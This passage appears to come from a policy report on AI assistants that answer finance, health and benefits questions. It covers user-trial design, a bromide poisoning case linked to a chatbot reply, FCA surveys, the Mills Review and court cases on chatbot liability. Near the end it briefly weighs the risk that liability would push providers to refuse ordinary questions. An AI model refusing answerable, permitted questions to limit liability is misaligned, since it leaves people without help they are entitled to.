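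Some cards should describe a parent who does qualify, so that always warning people they may lose the money doesn't improve an assistant's results. A control group should use only the official page. If that group does just as well, the assistant may save people time but doesn't make them better informed.

Comparing two versions takes many people. A tester needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 43% to 53% in correct decisions, at the usual 5% significance level. A small trial is still worth running, because 20 participants give an 88% chance of seeing at least one example of a misreading that affects one person in ten.

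### The bromide case

In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (*Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, 2025), Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe a patient who was harmed after using a chatbot. The 60-year-old man came to hospital believing that his neighbour was poisoning him, then developed hallucinations. His blood contained about 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital.

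The man had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He told the doctors that he had consulted ChatGPT before buying sodium bromide online. He used it in place of salt for three months.

The doctors didn't have access to his conversation with ChatGPT, but they thought from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide. It also included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

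The case makes it plausible that a chatbot's reply can contribute to a serious poisoning. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm. It also doesn't show what the chatbot told this man. The chatbot may have recommended bromide as a seasoning. Or the man may have asked a general chemistry question, learned that bromide can replace chloride in some non-food uses, such as disinfecting water, and drawn his own conclusion. The two faults would need different remedies, and nobody can tell which one occurred without seeing the conversation. Builders who want to investigate complaints therefore need to keep the question, the passages supplied and the reply, with the user's consent and for a limited time.

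### What people believe about their protection

In Britain, someone who gets bad advice from a regulated financial firm can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay. If the firm has failed, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme may pay instead. Neither generally helps a person who relied on a general-purpose chatbot.

Many young investors don't know this. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a survey from 24 July 2026 of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them.

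| Belief | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| AI-generated financial information is regulated | 44 |
| They would get compensation if AI advice went wrong | 32 |
| It is fine to make an investment decision based only on AI | 38 |
| AI can give inaccurate information | 73 |
| One needs to check the sources it refers to | 86 |

The first belief is wrong for general-purpose chatbots, which the FCA regards as unregulated, but a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within the FCA's remit. A person who has used both might reasonably be confused. The results apply only to young people interested in investing, and random error alone could move the 44% by about four points either way.

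In its April survey of people with bank accounts, the FCA described someone who had received investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool. Only 40% of respondents correctly identified that this person had no formal route to redress, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The misunderstanding therefore isn't limited to young people.

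### Do warnings and links change what people do?

Knowing that a chatbot can be wrong doesn't seem to be enough to make people check its answers. In the survey of young investors, 86% saw the need to check sources, and 38% thought AI alone was a fine basis for a decision. These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% must have held both views. Some of them may have counted checking the sources as part of using AI, but others probably agreed that they should check and don't do it.

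Records of what people do are better evidence than surveys. The Pew Research Center analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on only 1% of visits. Many of those searches were trivial, and someone who looks up an actor's age has no reason to open the source. People may check more often when they ask about a drug or a tax bill. Still, builders shouldn't count a link as a safeguard until they have confirmed from logs that users open it.

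In the trial by Bean and colleagues, Command R+ could search the web, but its users did no better than users of the other chatbots. The trial didn't test links separately, so it shows only that access to sources didn't solve the problem. GOV.UK Chat's rewritten introduction got most people in its research to understand that answers could be wrong, but people who understand this may still not check the answers.

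The wording and placement of a warning can make a difference. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its replies expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less and got more answers right. They relied less on its wrong answers, though some still followed them. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

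A warning probably works best when it is attached to a doubtful answer. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and users are willing to check 20. If every answer has the same notice, users can't tell which ones to check, and 20 random checks will find two of the errors on average. If the assistant instead marks 20 answers as doubtful and seven of the wrong ones are among them, checking those 20 finds seven. The benefit depends on the assistant marking wrong answers more often than right ones. Otherwise, the warnings are no better than a general notice, and they may make users trust the unmarked answers too much.

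Companies can also drop their warnings. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found that 26% of language models' answers to medical questions carried a disclaimer in 2022, but under 1% did in 2025. Better models may need fewer warnings, but the decline shows that a voluntary notice gives little protection if the company controls its wording.

For official guidance, a specific condition is usually more useful than a warning such as "This may be inaccurate," which gives a parent nothing to do. If the answer states an income limit, she knows what to check.

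### Who answers for a wrong answer in British finance

British financial regulation depends on what a business does, whatever technology it uses. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA's board commissioned from one of its executive directors, explains how this applies to AI. A firm needs authorisation if it carries on a regulated activity by way of business. Regulated advice means a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. Guidance gives information or narrows the options, generally without making a personal recommendation.

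A bank that uses a chatbot has the same obligations as one that uses call-centre staff. Under the Consumer Duty, it must act to deliver good outcomes for its customers, and under the Senior Managers Regime, named people are accountable for its conduct. The bank remains responsible even if another company supplied the model.

General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. "The ISA allowance is £20,000" is information, but "With your savings and your age, put £15,000 into this fund" looks much more like advice, and a single conversation can move from one to the other without the user noticing. Mills found that such tools could offer highly personalised recommendations from outside the FCA's regulatory perimeter, while authorised firms report that the rules restrict them from offering similar support.

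Mills nevertheless concluded that the overall framework was sound. The main short-term recommendation was that, within three to six months of the July 2026 report, the FCA review how people use general-purpose models for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm could result. The FCA could then change its own guidance, ask the government to move the regulatory perimeter, or leave things as they are. It can't extend the perimeter alone because the Treasury sets it. In the longer term, Mills wants the FCA to seek stronger powers, including direct powers under consumer and competition law.

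The FCA responded on 19 October in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), a speech by Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. EconoTimes reports that the regulator was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work. Rusu asked providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice, but the FCA set no deadline.

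The same day, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice. The examples introduce no new requirements, but they include the testing of results across different groups of customers, which would bring some firms closer to the user trials described above. In November, the FCA issued a statement on AI agents, which can act for a customer as well as answer questions. It warned firms to communicate transparently, as O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*.

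### Health software and the courts

In the United States, the FDA approves the text of a prescription drug's label but not a chatbot's paraphrase of it. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for uses such as diagnosing or treating disease. A general assistant whose maker disclaims those uses may therefore not count as one, even if millions of people use it for them. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes from the definition some software that supports clinicians' decisions, provided the clinicians can review the reasons for its recommendations. This exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients.

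The FDA revised its guidance on this kind of software in January 2026. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said that software that only provides information doesn't need FDA regulation. An assistant that repeats the Tylenol label seems to fit that description, but one that works out a dose for a particular patient with liver disease may not. The distinction resembles the British one between guidance and advice, and it is just as hard to apply during a conversation.

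A person who has lost money can also sue. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a traveller could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the reply linked to the page stating this.

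Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and that the customer, Moffatt, could have found the right information through the link. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, whereas the man with bromide poisoning apparently hadn't kept one of the reply he received.

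The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a company's statements about its own terms. A bank or council that runs an assistant is in a similar position, but OpenAI is not when ChatGPT misstates an airline's policy or a tax rule.

The result can be different for a general-purpose tool. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. A court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because of its warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes. The case shows that a disclaimer can help protect the company even if it does little for the user. It doesn't settle what would happen if someone took a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice, because the journalist hadn't believed the claim and defamation law differs from the law on bad advice.

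### New duties or existing rules?

The argument for new duties starts with how much AI assistants influence people and how little protection those people have. About 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools for financial advice, according to Mills, but they lose the usual routes to redress when they use one. Most losses are also too small to justify a lawsuit. A saver who owes £80 in tax after an error about ISAs won't hire a lawyer, although the same error may have reached thousands of people. Unlike an individual user, the provider can correct the error for everyone at once.

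Commercial incentives strengthen this argument. Mills expects subscriptions, referral fees and paid placement to develop in AI tools, which could give a provider a reason to favour some products. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and advisers, calls for a level playing field between authorised firms and the AI tools that compete with them. Her argument may still be sound even though her members would gain from stricter rules for their rivals.

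Those who prefer the existing rules can point out that most people wouldn't otherwise consult an adviser, since only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice. If a provider were liable for every wrong answer, the easiest way to limit its liability would be to refuse more questions, including those that an official page answers. Rules can also date quickly. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026. Ashley Alder, who chairs the FCA, credits its broad principles with helping it keep pace. Respondents to the review didn't ask for a new system either, although many of them were firms that already work within the present one.

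Existing rules seem adequate when a regulated firm or a public body runs the assistant, because someone identifiable is already responsible for what it tells people. They seem weak for general-purpose assistants, whose users often don't know they lack this protection. Extending full advice regulation to every conversation about money would probably do more harm than good. Narrower duties would avoid most of that harm, and nobody would have to decide where guidance ends and advice begins. A provider could have to show the source and date of any official figure, let users keep a copy of the conversation, and correct a reported error within a fixed time.

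Disclaimers are the easiest duty to impose, but present evidence suggests they are the least likely to change what people do. They could still correct the false belief about compensation if they appeared when an assistant starts making personal recommendations, not only in the terms of use. The period Mills suggested for the perimeter review ends in early January 2027.
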